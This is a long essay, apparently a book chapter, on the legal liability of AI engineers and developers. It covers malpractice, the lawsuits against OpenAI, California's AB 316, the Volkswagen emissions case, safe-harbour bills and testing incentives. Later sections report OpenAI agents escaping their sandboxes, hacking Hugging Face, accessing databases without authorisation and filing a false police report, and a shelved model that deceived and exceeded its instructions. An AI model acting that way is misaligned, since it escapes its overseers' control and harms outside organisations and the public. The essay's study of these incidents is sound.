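*Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) describes the main exception. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court held computer consultants to a professional standard because of their "superior knowledge and expertise." In 1986, an Indiana court had similarly compared a client who orders custom software to a patient seeking treatment rather than a customer buying seed corn.

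Most later courts disagreed, reasoning that programmers lacked the usual marks of a profession, such as uniform training, standards set by the occupation itself, and state licences. In 2014 Monsanto accused a software company of professional negligence for failing to deliver a working product on time, but a federal court in Minnesota rejected the claim. The court said *Diversified Graphics* was different because the consultants there had worked for an accounting firm, and clients could already sue accountants for malpractice. Tobey, a lawyer who advises technology companies, thinks this misreads the earlier decision, which relied on the consultants' knowledge of computers.

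Tobey expected courts to reconsider once software began to replace doctors and lawyers. If a program makes a diagnosis and no doctor checks it, the programmer may be the only person an injured patient can hold responsible.

Programmers could still be liable for ordinary negligence after courts rejected software malpractice. Most of the disputes were between businesses over failed projects, so recognising malpractice would mainly have cost software firms money. Still, the rejection kept engineers from being in the same position as surgeons, whom injured patients will probably think of suing first.

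Before responsible-AI practices existed, an employed engineer in the United States bore very little civil liability in practice. She could be liable for carelessly injuring someone, but the victim would nearly always sue her employer, which would usually bear the cost. The practices therefore cannot have relieved her of much liability. Freelancers and the founders of small firms were more exposed because they had no employer to pay for them.

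### Choi's argument about professional standards

Some legal scholars want courts to look more closely at what engineers do. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) concludes that the law should not yet treat people who build AI models as professionals.

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case, it decides only whether the defendant departed from the customary practices of the field, and it may not second-guess those practices. Experts usually have to testify about what the practices are. A practice can count as customary even if most practitioners dislike it, as long as it belongs to an accepted school of thought.

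The choice of standard could decide a case about the loan model. Under the ordinary standard, a jury might find the modeller careless for choosing a version based on overall accuracy without asking who its errors would harm. Under the customary standard, he could call other modellers to testify that they choose models in the same way. Choi stresses that a professional standard is not necessarily higher than the ordinary one. It does help claimants in one way, since defendants cannot exclude liability for malpractice by contract.

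Choi would apply the professional standard only to occupations that meet three conditions:

1. The work depends on personal judgement, because the underlying science is uncertain.
2. Serious harm is unavoidable even when practitioners are competent.
3. Society needs the service despite that harm.

AI modelling only just meets the first condition. Modellers choose learning algorithms, initial settings and training data partly by trial and error, and often can't explain why one choice works better than another. But much of the remaining work is routine or follows established mathematics, so experts may eventually agree on standards for it. AI modelling meets the second condition more easily, because even well-made models make errors.

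Choi thought AI did not meet the third condition in 2024, because most AI services improved on something that already existed and people could manage without them. Choi also doubted that society should let an occupation govern itself when some of its leading members were warning that their work could threaten human existence.

Choi argues that liability for AI should develop as it did for aviation. In 1938 the First Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because nobody could yet control aircraft as reliably as cars, crashes did serious harm, and flying was neither common nor essential. That classification supported strict liability for crashes, but courts moved away from strict liability as flying became safer and more ordinary. Choi recommends strict liability for AI now and a change once society depends on the technology. Courts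 would then apply the malpractice standard to work that still rests on judgement, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts have agreed on a baseline.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who reviewed the article for Jotwell, also prefers strict liability for the near term. She uses OpenAI to show how much the later choice between reasonable care and a professional standard could matter. In March 2023 the company published an account of the harms its model might cause and its attempts to reduce them. A jury applying reasonable care could find these attempts inadequate, or conclude that OpenAI should have released the model less widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it did more than most of its competitors, which might be enough if the industry's usual precautions were minimal.

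Crootof adds that words such as "serious" and "essential" are vague, and that judges, who choose the standard, may create precedents that are hard to undo. She also suggests that courts could apply different standards to different parts of AI work. That seems sensible for the loan team, because a jury doesn't need a machine-learning expert to judge whether the data engineer should have told somebody about the deleted records.

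Under a malpractice standard, a court would examine the engineer's own decisions, but her employer would still be vicariously liable for them. Under strict liability, the court would probably pay less attention to her decisions, because the claimant would not have to show that anyone was careless. Choi writes that the entity that creates a risk should ordinarily be responsible for the resulting injuries. For a commercial model, that entity would normally be a company.

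### Whom the complaints name

People who say that a chatbot harmed them have brought many of their lawsuits against OpenAI. They often also name Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder, but rarely anyone below him:

- Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, sued three OpenAI companies and Altman, according to the amended complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), a litigation and advocacy group.
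- An anonymous woman named four OpenAI companies and Altman in Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).
- Florida named five companies and Altman in Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026).
- Kristie Carrier named three companies and Altman over the death of Alice Carrier. The claims in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.
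- Scott Winters named three companies, Altman, ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026).

In general, a company officer such as Altman is personally liable for a wrong only if he took part in it or directed it, so the plaintiffs have to describe what he did. Winters' lawyers, for example, allege that Altman sped up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 and deliberately bypassed safety procedures. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Florida's consumer law allows claims against officers who directed deceptive practices or knowingly permitted them, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney), a legal newsletter.

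The Winters case comes closest to engineers. Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, says ChatGPT advised him to stay in his recliner and avoid moving much instead of seeking medical help for dizzy spells. In July 2025 he nearly died when blood clots reached his lungs. Tobey predicted a similar situation, in which a patient relies on software with no doctor in between.

His complaint describes the ten unidentified employees as executives, officers, managers and engineers who took part in decisions to bypass OpenAI's safety-testing procedures and release GPT-4o early. Plaintiffs in California often use "John Doe" as a placeholder for people they can't yet identify, so these engineers may never become real defendants. But the lawyers make a more specific allegation than a placeholder requires, accusing the employees of compressing the safety tests "in violation of established protocols" and overriding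 recommendations to delay. The lawyers would have had a harder time explaining what these employees did wrong if OpenAI had had no such procedures, so a responsible-AI practice has increased the engineers' legal exposure, at least on paper.

No court appears to have decided whether any individual is personally liable for what ChatGPT produced. A San Francisco court has coordinated many of the California cases, and the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Altman among the defendants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original coordination request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

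In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss the suit because the family had already filed another in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling keeps Altman in the case but does not decide whether he did anything wrong.

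In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the founders' own liability undecided.

Thirteen more suits against OpenAI followed on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Most engineers do not decide what their company tells parents, so these accusations do not fit individual staff well.

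The other five suits are private. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the others, on behalf of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide and two adults who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. The announcement alleges that OpenAI decided to release a dangerous product and does not mention any engineer's conduct.

### The escaped agents and California's AB 316

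Companies have also had to answer for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026 hundreds of agents escaped from supposedly protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered this only days later, according to *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, a complaint Platkin LLP filed in November.

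In August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls or oversight. Alabama then issued a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) names Altman in its headline, but the subpoena demands a response from the company. In October, Iowa's lawsuit included a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

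Four advocacy groups brought the November complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their lawyers cite later incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The lawyers also quote Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI, but the groups are suing only the companies. They want a court order under California's unfair competition law, not compensation. An order to change how a company tests its agents has to bind the company because no single engineer could carry it out.

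Since January 1, 2026, a developer in this position cannot defend itself in a Californian civil court by arguing that the agents acted on their own. The rule comes from AB 316, which the state Assembly passed by 78 votes to none according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and is now in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording is not limited to companies, so an engineer who was sued would lose the defence too.

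*California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, by the law firm Baker Botts, connects California's AB 316 with a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, and Baker Botts thinks American courts would probably have rejected it too. If so, AB 316 mostly confirms existing law.

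The statute does not create strict liability, so the claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with somebody else. This leaves much of Matthias' responsibility gap open. The maker of his adaptive lift could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the lift had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the fault. If the court agreed, the stranded executive might get nothing. Developers of agents will find that argument harder to make after the events of July, because they now know that agents can escape.

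Defendants can still ask a jury to blame other people. The law refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", and an AI system is presumably neither. Jurors who would have blamed the system have to assign that share of the blame to someone else, perhaps the user or the victim, as mock jurors often did in a study by Nguyen and colleagues.

Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, because these could show that the companies took reasonable care. Such records can help the defence but, unlike a safe harbour, do not guarantee protection. They can also help the claimant if they show that an engineer reported a danger and her managers ignored it.

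### When engineers go to prison

An employer can pay an engineer's damages, but an engineer sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally. Prosecutors have sometimes charged individual engineers, and the best-known software case is Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

James Liang worked in Volkswagen's diesel development department in Germany. From about 2006, he and his colleagues designed a new diesel engine for the American market and realised that it could not meet US emissions limits. They wrote software to detect official tests, and Volkswagen assigned Liang to calibrate it to recognise the driving patterns that US regulators used. He later moved to California to help launch the cars, and attended some of the meetings where Volkswagen staff told regulators that the vehicles complied with the law.

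The Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* records that Liang pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. He admitted helping to continue the lies after an independent study found on-road emissions more than 30 times higher than in the test. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison. According to DW, the judge also fined Liang $200,000, ten times what prosecutors had asked for, although Liang had cooperated with them.

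German courts took longer. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud over the diesel scandal, which had become public in September 2015 (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison. Hanno Jelden, whom Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) calls a former top engineer, received two years and seven months.

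The other two received suspended sentences. The most senior of the four, the head of development for the Volkswagen brand, got the shortest sentence, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal*. All four could still appeal, and proceedings against another 31 people were open at the time. Responsibility in this case did not simply fall on the most senior or most junior staff.

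Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's deal with Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, required him to pay €4.1 million towards damage of about €300 million attributed to him. In October 2026 a court ruled that the shareholders' approval of the deal was invalid.

Unlike most engineers whose AI systems cause harm, Liang knew that his software was meant to deceive regulators, and it worked as he intended. The crime was the deception, so prosecutors did not have to ask whether he should have foreseen a rare failure or trace a particular death to his calibration. He had also joined in lying to the regulators, so he could not plausibly claim that he had only completed a technical task. Volkswagen had assigned him the work, but that did not excuse him.

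The loan team's data engineer, by contrast, deleted incomplete records without meaning to deceive anybody, and the resulting model worked worse than the team believed. Even if he was careless, carelessness alone is rarely a crime. There are exceptions, especially when somebody dies. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide, for example, although she had not meant to hurt anyone. But she was sitting at the wheel when the car hit Elaine Herzberg, whereas many other people's decisions usually come between an engineer's mistake and any injury.

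An engineer on the loan team would be much closer to Liang's position if the bank planned its own check on self-employed applicants and she programmed the model to recognise the check and approve everyone in it. Prosecutors could then charge her with fraud, even if her manager had ordered the change and a review board had approved the release.

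## When following a safety process limits legal liability

A review board's approval does not excuse fraud, but it can matter a great deal when somebody accuses a company of carelessness. Depending on the law, a safety process can have one of three effects in court:

- It can be evidence of reasonable care. The company shows the jury its tests and reviews, and the jury decides how much weight they deserve.
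- It can create a rebuttable presumption. The court assumes that the product was safe unless the claimant proves otherwise.
- It can give immunity. The company owes nothing even if the claimant proves that it was careless.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. American negligence law normally has none, and treats a safety process only as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be careless. A software company can likewise be found negligent even if it tests its models as thoroughly as its competitors do. Under strict liability, testing does not excuse a company from paying compensation, though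 it may persuade a jury not to add punitive damages.

### How judges and prosecutors treat internal procedures

Judges do not always check whether a procedure worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Employers had responded to civil rights law by creating anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and similar structures. Over this period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman argued that companies were in effect shaping the law meant to govern them, because judges adopted the companies' own idea of compliance.

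An AI developer could benefit in the same way if a judge saw that it had a review board and did not ask what the board had reviewed. But Edelman's team found that judges deferred most when they could not directly observe what they had to rule on, and a model's error rate is much easier to observe than an employer's motives. If a claimant can show how often the loan model rejected reliable self-employed borrowers, the judge has less reason to rely on the company's paperwork.

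Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have allowed judges to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme, and prosecutors consider such programmes when deciding whom to charge. In a 1999 article on the "paradox of compliance", William Laufer, a scholar of corporate crime, argued that companies spend just enough on compliance to earn this leniency and then blame the employees who broke the rules. Senior managers may even take less care because they feel protected.

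Suppose the software company requires engineers to report every deletion of data but gives them no time to do it. When the wrongful rejections come to light, the company can produce the rule and name the data engineer who ignored it. Critics usually fear that responsible-AI practices protect engineers, but Laufer's argument implies that they can also protect the company at an engineer's expense. The argument concerns incentives, however, and applies mainly to criminal and regulatory penalties. In an ordinary civil case the rule would not help the company much, because vicarious liability usually applies even when an employee disobeyed instructions.

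### Maryland's presumption of safety

Maryland's HB 712 would have turned good process from evidence into a presumption. The bill, published as the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), would have let people sue developers and deployers over dangerous or defective AI systems. The court would have presumed that a system was neither if its developer had done all of the following:

- tested and audited the system, and documented this, in line with industry best practices
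- mitigated foreseeable risks "to the extent possible"
- disclosed those risks and mitigations directly to deployers and consumers
- considered and mitigated risks to minors, if minors were likely to use it.

The bill covered both financial harm and systems that control credit decisions, so the 600 self-employed applicants, who might have no claim under existing law, could have sued the software company. The company would have struggled to claim the presumption, even if its tests of overall accuracy matched industry practice, because it never told the bank that the training data left out most self-employed borrowers.

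In its testimony, *Civil Actions* (2026), the Maryland Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, supported the bill but criticised the presumption for rewarding best practices rather than safe outcomes. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce objected to the whole bill in *House Bill 712* (2026), calling the proposed liability uncertain and expansive.

The presumption would probably have mattered less than either side suggested. A claimant alleging defective design already had to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, and a developer that had mitigated every foreseeable risk as far as possible would probably have won anyway. The bill also left other claims in place. As the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) explains, the state already applies strict liability to defective products. If a court accepted that an AI system is a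 product, a claimant could sue under that law and avoid the presumption.

A committee hearing took place in February 2026, but the legislature's session ended in April without passing the bill.

### Immunity in return for documents

The federal RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, could make developers immune from civil liability for errors in products used by "learned professionals" such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card would have to describe the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations at least as rigorously as the developer's peers do. The model specification would set out how the developer intends the system to behave. The developer would also have to explain the product's known failures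 clearly to the professionals who use it.

If a diagnostic program then missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but not the developer. If the doctor had relied on the program reasonably, the patient might get nothing. But the developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly, or if someone was harmed because it failed to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

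The RISE Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee on December 1, 2025, its proposed start date. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Illinois' SB 3444 concerned much larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is formally called, defines a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had:

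- published a safety and security protocol, a summary of how it tests for and reduces these risks, and followed it before release
- published a report on the model's test results when it released the model.

The bill set no minimum standard for the tests and did not require an independent audit. A developer could redact trade secrets without explaining why. It could also satisfy the conditions by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

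The wording protects a "developer", meaning a person or organisation that has trained a frontier model. A court might decide that this includes the engineers who ran the training. If it decided otherwise, victims could sue the engineers for carelessness but not the company, which has far more money.

### OpenAI's change of position

In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). The bill's approach resembled a request OpenAI made in August 2025, when Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California's governor to let companies satisfy state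 law by following federal or international frameworks.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Two law professors whom Munis interviewed also criticized the bill. Anat Lior said that proving intent would be very hard, and Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Even the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability.

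In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444. It said it had backed the bill for its contribution to consistent safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for endorsement. This explanation is not very convincing, because the safe harbour was the bill's central provision, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". But OpenAI also endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which Anthropic supported too.

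SB 3444 missed several deadlines, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, where it had started, according to its official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The governor signed SB 315 in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

### What an extra test is worth to the developer

An example shows how these rules could affect safety. A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. An extra round of testing would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm, the probability multiplied by the damage, would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so the test is worth doing.

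Suppose the developer can afford to pay $1 billion, the victims always sue and can show that the model harmed them, and SB 3444 covers this kind of harm. The developer has published the documents the bill requires, and they do not promise the extra test.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it tested. Testing lowers its expected cost from $20 million to $15 million, of which $5 million is for the test and $10 million is for the remaining risk.

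Under negligence, the court asks whether skipping the test was careless. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The test meets that standard, so a developer that skips it faces $20 million in expected liability, while one that runs it has taken reasonable care and pays only the $5 million cost of the test.

Under the Illinois shield, a developer that was not reckless pays nothing for the harm, whether or not it runs the test. Spending $5 million on the test therefore does not reduce its liability.

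| Legal rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | Saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Illinois shield | $0 | $5 million | –$5 million |

A negligence rule gives the developer the strongest reason to test, but only because a developer that tests doesn't have to pay for the remaining $10 million of expected harm, which the victims bear. Strict liability compensates victims in full. Under the shield, victims bear all of the harm, and the developer saves money by skipping a test worth twice its cost.

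The shield would not apply if the developer had promised the test in its published protocol and then skipped it, because the shield requires a developer to follow its own protocol. But the developer writes the protocol, so it would have a reason to promise less. A developer that knew about the 2% risk and ignored it might also lose the shield, because it might count as reckless. And because the shield covers only very large harms, a careless developer could owe the full amount for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1 billion.

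The negligence figures are also optimistic. Victims normally have to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful. In this example the test would have prevented only half of the harms, which falls just short of "more likely than not". A court that applied the rule strictly would reject the claim, and the developer would again save $5 million by not testing. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that American courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. For example, they often presume that a person would have heeded a warning that a manufacturer failed to give.

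### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Liability also deters less when a company cannot afford the damages. If the developer in the example had only $400 million, it could lose no more than that. Under strict liability, its expected cost would be $8 million without the test and $9 million with it, so it would rather not test. Under negligence, testing would reduce its expected cost from $8 million to $5 million. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence partly for this reason. Under that rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that careful testing might save the company from bankruptcy, an argument that does not work under strict liability.

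For the largest risks, even negligence liability may not give developers enough reason to take precautions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The most thorough of three safety programmes would cost $200 million and cut the chance to 0.1%, preventing $3.8 billion of expected harm. But because the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion, its expected liability without the programme is only $100 million. The threat of damages alone would therefore not justify spending $200 million, although Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the programme.

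Supporters of a liability shield can argue that the prospect of ruin might stop companies from releasing useful models at all. Ramakrishnan takes a version of this concern seriously, because much of a model's benefit goes to people who never pay its developer, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might release too little. But Ramakrishnan would let courts limit liability in particular kinds of case, which would not require excusing every careless developer that published the right documents.

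### When safety work helps the claimant

A company's safety documents can also be used against it. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI replied in court that its testing had been thorough and covered users' mental health, and that its published scorecard showed the model had passed. Both sides rely on the same tests. Ramakrishnan cites the case as evidence that claimants have good reason to investigate how developers manage risk.

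Public promises also create legal risk. Maryland's HB 712 would have let people sue if they reasonably relied on a developer's specific claim about a product's safety, the claim was false, and the developer had been careless. General opinions about quality would not have counted, which gives companies a legal reason to keep their principles vague. The software company, for example, could have safely published "We care about fairness," but it could have been sued over "we tested the model on self-employed applicants" if that was untrue.

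Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that some voluntary commitments should support a legal duty of care. Governments in the United States and Britain asked developers to make safety commitments, partly to protect the public, and may have regulated less because they relied on those commitments. Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing similarly argue that voluntary commitments delay regulation, but Ramakrishnan uses this point to argue that companies should be held to their promises.

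Companies may look for fewer problems if what they find can be used against them in court. If a test reveals that a model encourages self-harm and the company releases it anyway, claimants can use the result to show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Without the test, they have less evidence that the company knew or that the model caused the harm. Courts have long faced this problem with makers of toxic substances. Ramakrishnan considers it worse for frontier AI because society depends on developers to discover poorly understood risks.

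The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what people do with it, so the victims of a cyberattack may be able to prove which model the attacker used. A developer that lets anyone download the model has less control over misuse but can face less legal risk, because the victims may never be able to trace the attack to the developer.

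Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that a model caused harm would become even more damaging to the company. A safe harbour could help if it protected companies that searched for problems and disclosed what they found. The RISE Act does this only in part, because its 30-day deadline for reporting a serious failure starts when the developer discovers it. A developer that does not look for failures therefore has nothing to report.

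Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could instead impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that building on tort law was better than detailed regulation, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities were emerging.

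There is little direct evidence of how strongly liability discourages testing at AI companies. Many frontier developers publish detailed test results despite the lawsuits they face, so fear of liability does not stop all testing, but nobody outside the companies knows which tests they decided not to run.

### Laws that require a process without a shield

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety documents but gives them no immunity in return. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must notify an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation,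 including for false statements about catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 does not specify how a court should decide a victim's claim. It replaced SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes liability for catastrophic harm as the earlier bill's most controversial provision. In a lawsuit, a developer's framework is simply evidence that either side can use.

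OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company proposed compulsory monitoring for models that bypass security controls during training or testing and expose other organisations' confidential data (Kim, 2026, *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*). A duty to watch for such failures would partly answer Ramakrishnan's concern, because a developer could no longer protect itself by not looking for them.

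Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and transparency reports start a year later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. State officials will enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments clarified that the law creates no civil liability. An auditor can discover that a company has not followed its own framework, and neither SB 3444 nor SB 53 would guarantee such a check.

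Some proposals would make developers liable by default. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports Illinois bill HB 5044, which is based on EPIC's model legislation and under which chatbot companies could be strictly liable for harm. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed strict liability for highly capable, general and autonomous systems in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He included safe harbours for systems that are weak or narrow, or whose developers can give strong guarantees of safety. Developers who qualify by making a safer system would still face ordinary liability for carelessness, so they would get much less protection than the Illinois shield offers.

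The European Union has extended strict liability to a wider range of products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. These presumptions help victims, unlike Maryland's, which would have helped developers that followed good practice.

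A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence depends on what could have been known, so a company cannot use it just because it chose not to look. If the power plant were in Europe and its detector came under the directive, the cleaner with the broken arm could claim compensation from the manufacturer without finding out which engineer knew about the dry July footage. The 600 self-employed loan applicants could not use the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

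## Whether responsible-AI practices reduce harm

A law that rewards developers for following a safety process is worth having only if the process makes people safer. Evidence on this comes in four kinds. Suppose the software company starts requiring all its teams to test their models on self-employed applicants:

1. The company has adopted a practice if teams run the test and file the results.
2. The practice has changed a decision if a team lead sees the results and postpones a release.
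3. It has changed a system's behaviour if the retrained model wrongly rejects 5% of reliable self-employed borrowers instead of 30%.
4. It has reduced harm if fewer self-employed people go without loans they would have repaid.

None of these steps guarantees the next. The team lead might read the results and release the model anyway, or release the same model a month later. Even if retraining works, the bank's loan officers might distrust the new scores and reject the same applicants by hand.

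Deng and colleagues describe wider use of toolkits and guidelines. This is evidence of adoption, not of reduced harm, and only two of their 161 studies included controlled experiments.

Defenders of responsible-AI practices can offer more than adoption figures. An engineer can't fix an error she hasn't noticed, and a test or an outside audit can find errors her team didn't think to look for. If such an error injures people, correcting it will reduce the injuries, provided people keep using the system as before. Defenders can also cite test results that stopped a release, error rates that fell steeply after audits, and a simple surgical checklist that seems to have saved lives.

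### Tests that changed a decision

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

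OpenAI gave up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is good evidence that testing changed a decision. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was due to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) notes that AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

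Nobody knows how many people the shelved model would have harmed. Holding back a public release also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, addresses that danger with plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

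Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it. The objection matters for safety as well as democracy, because the same executives could see similar results next year and release the model.

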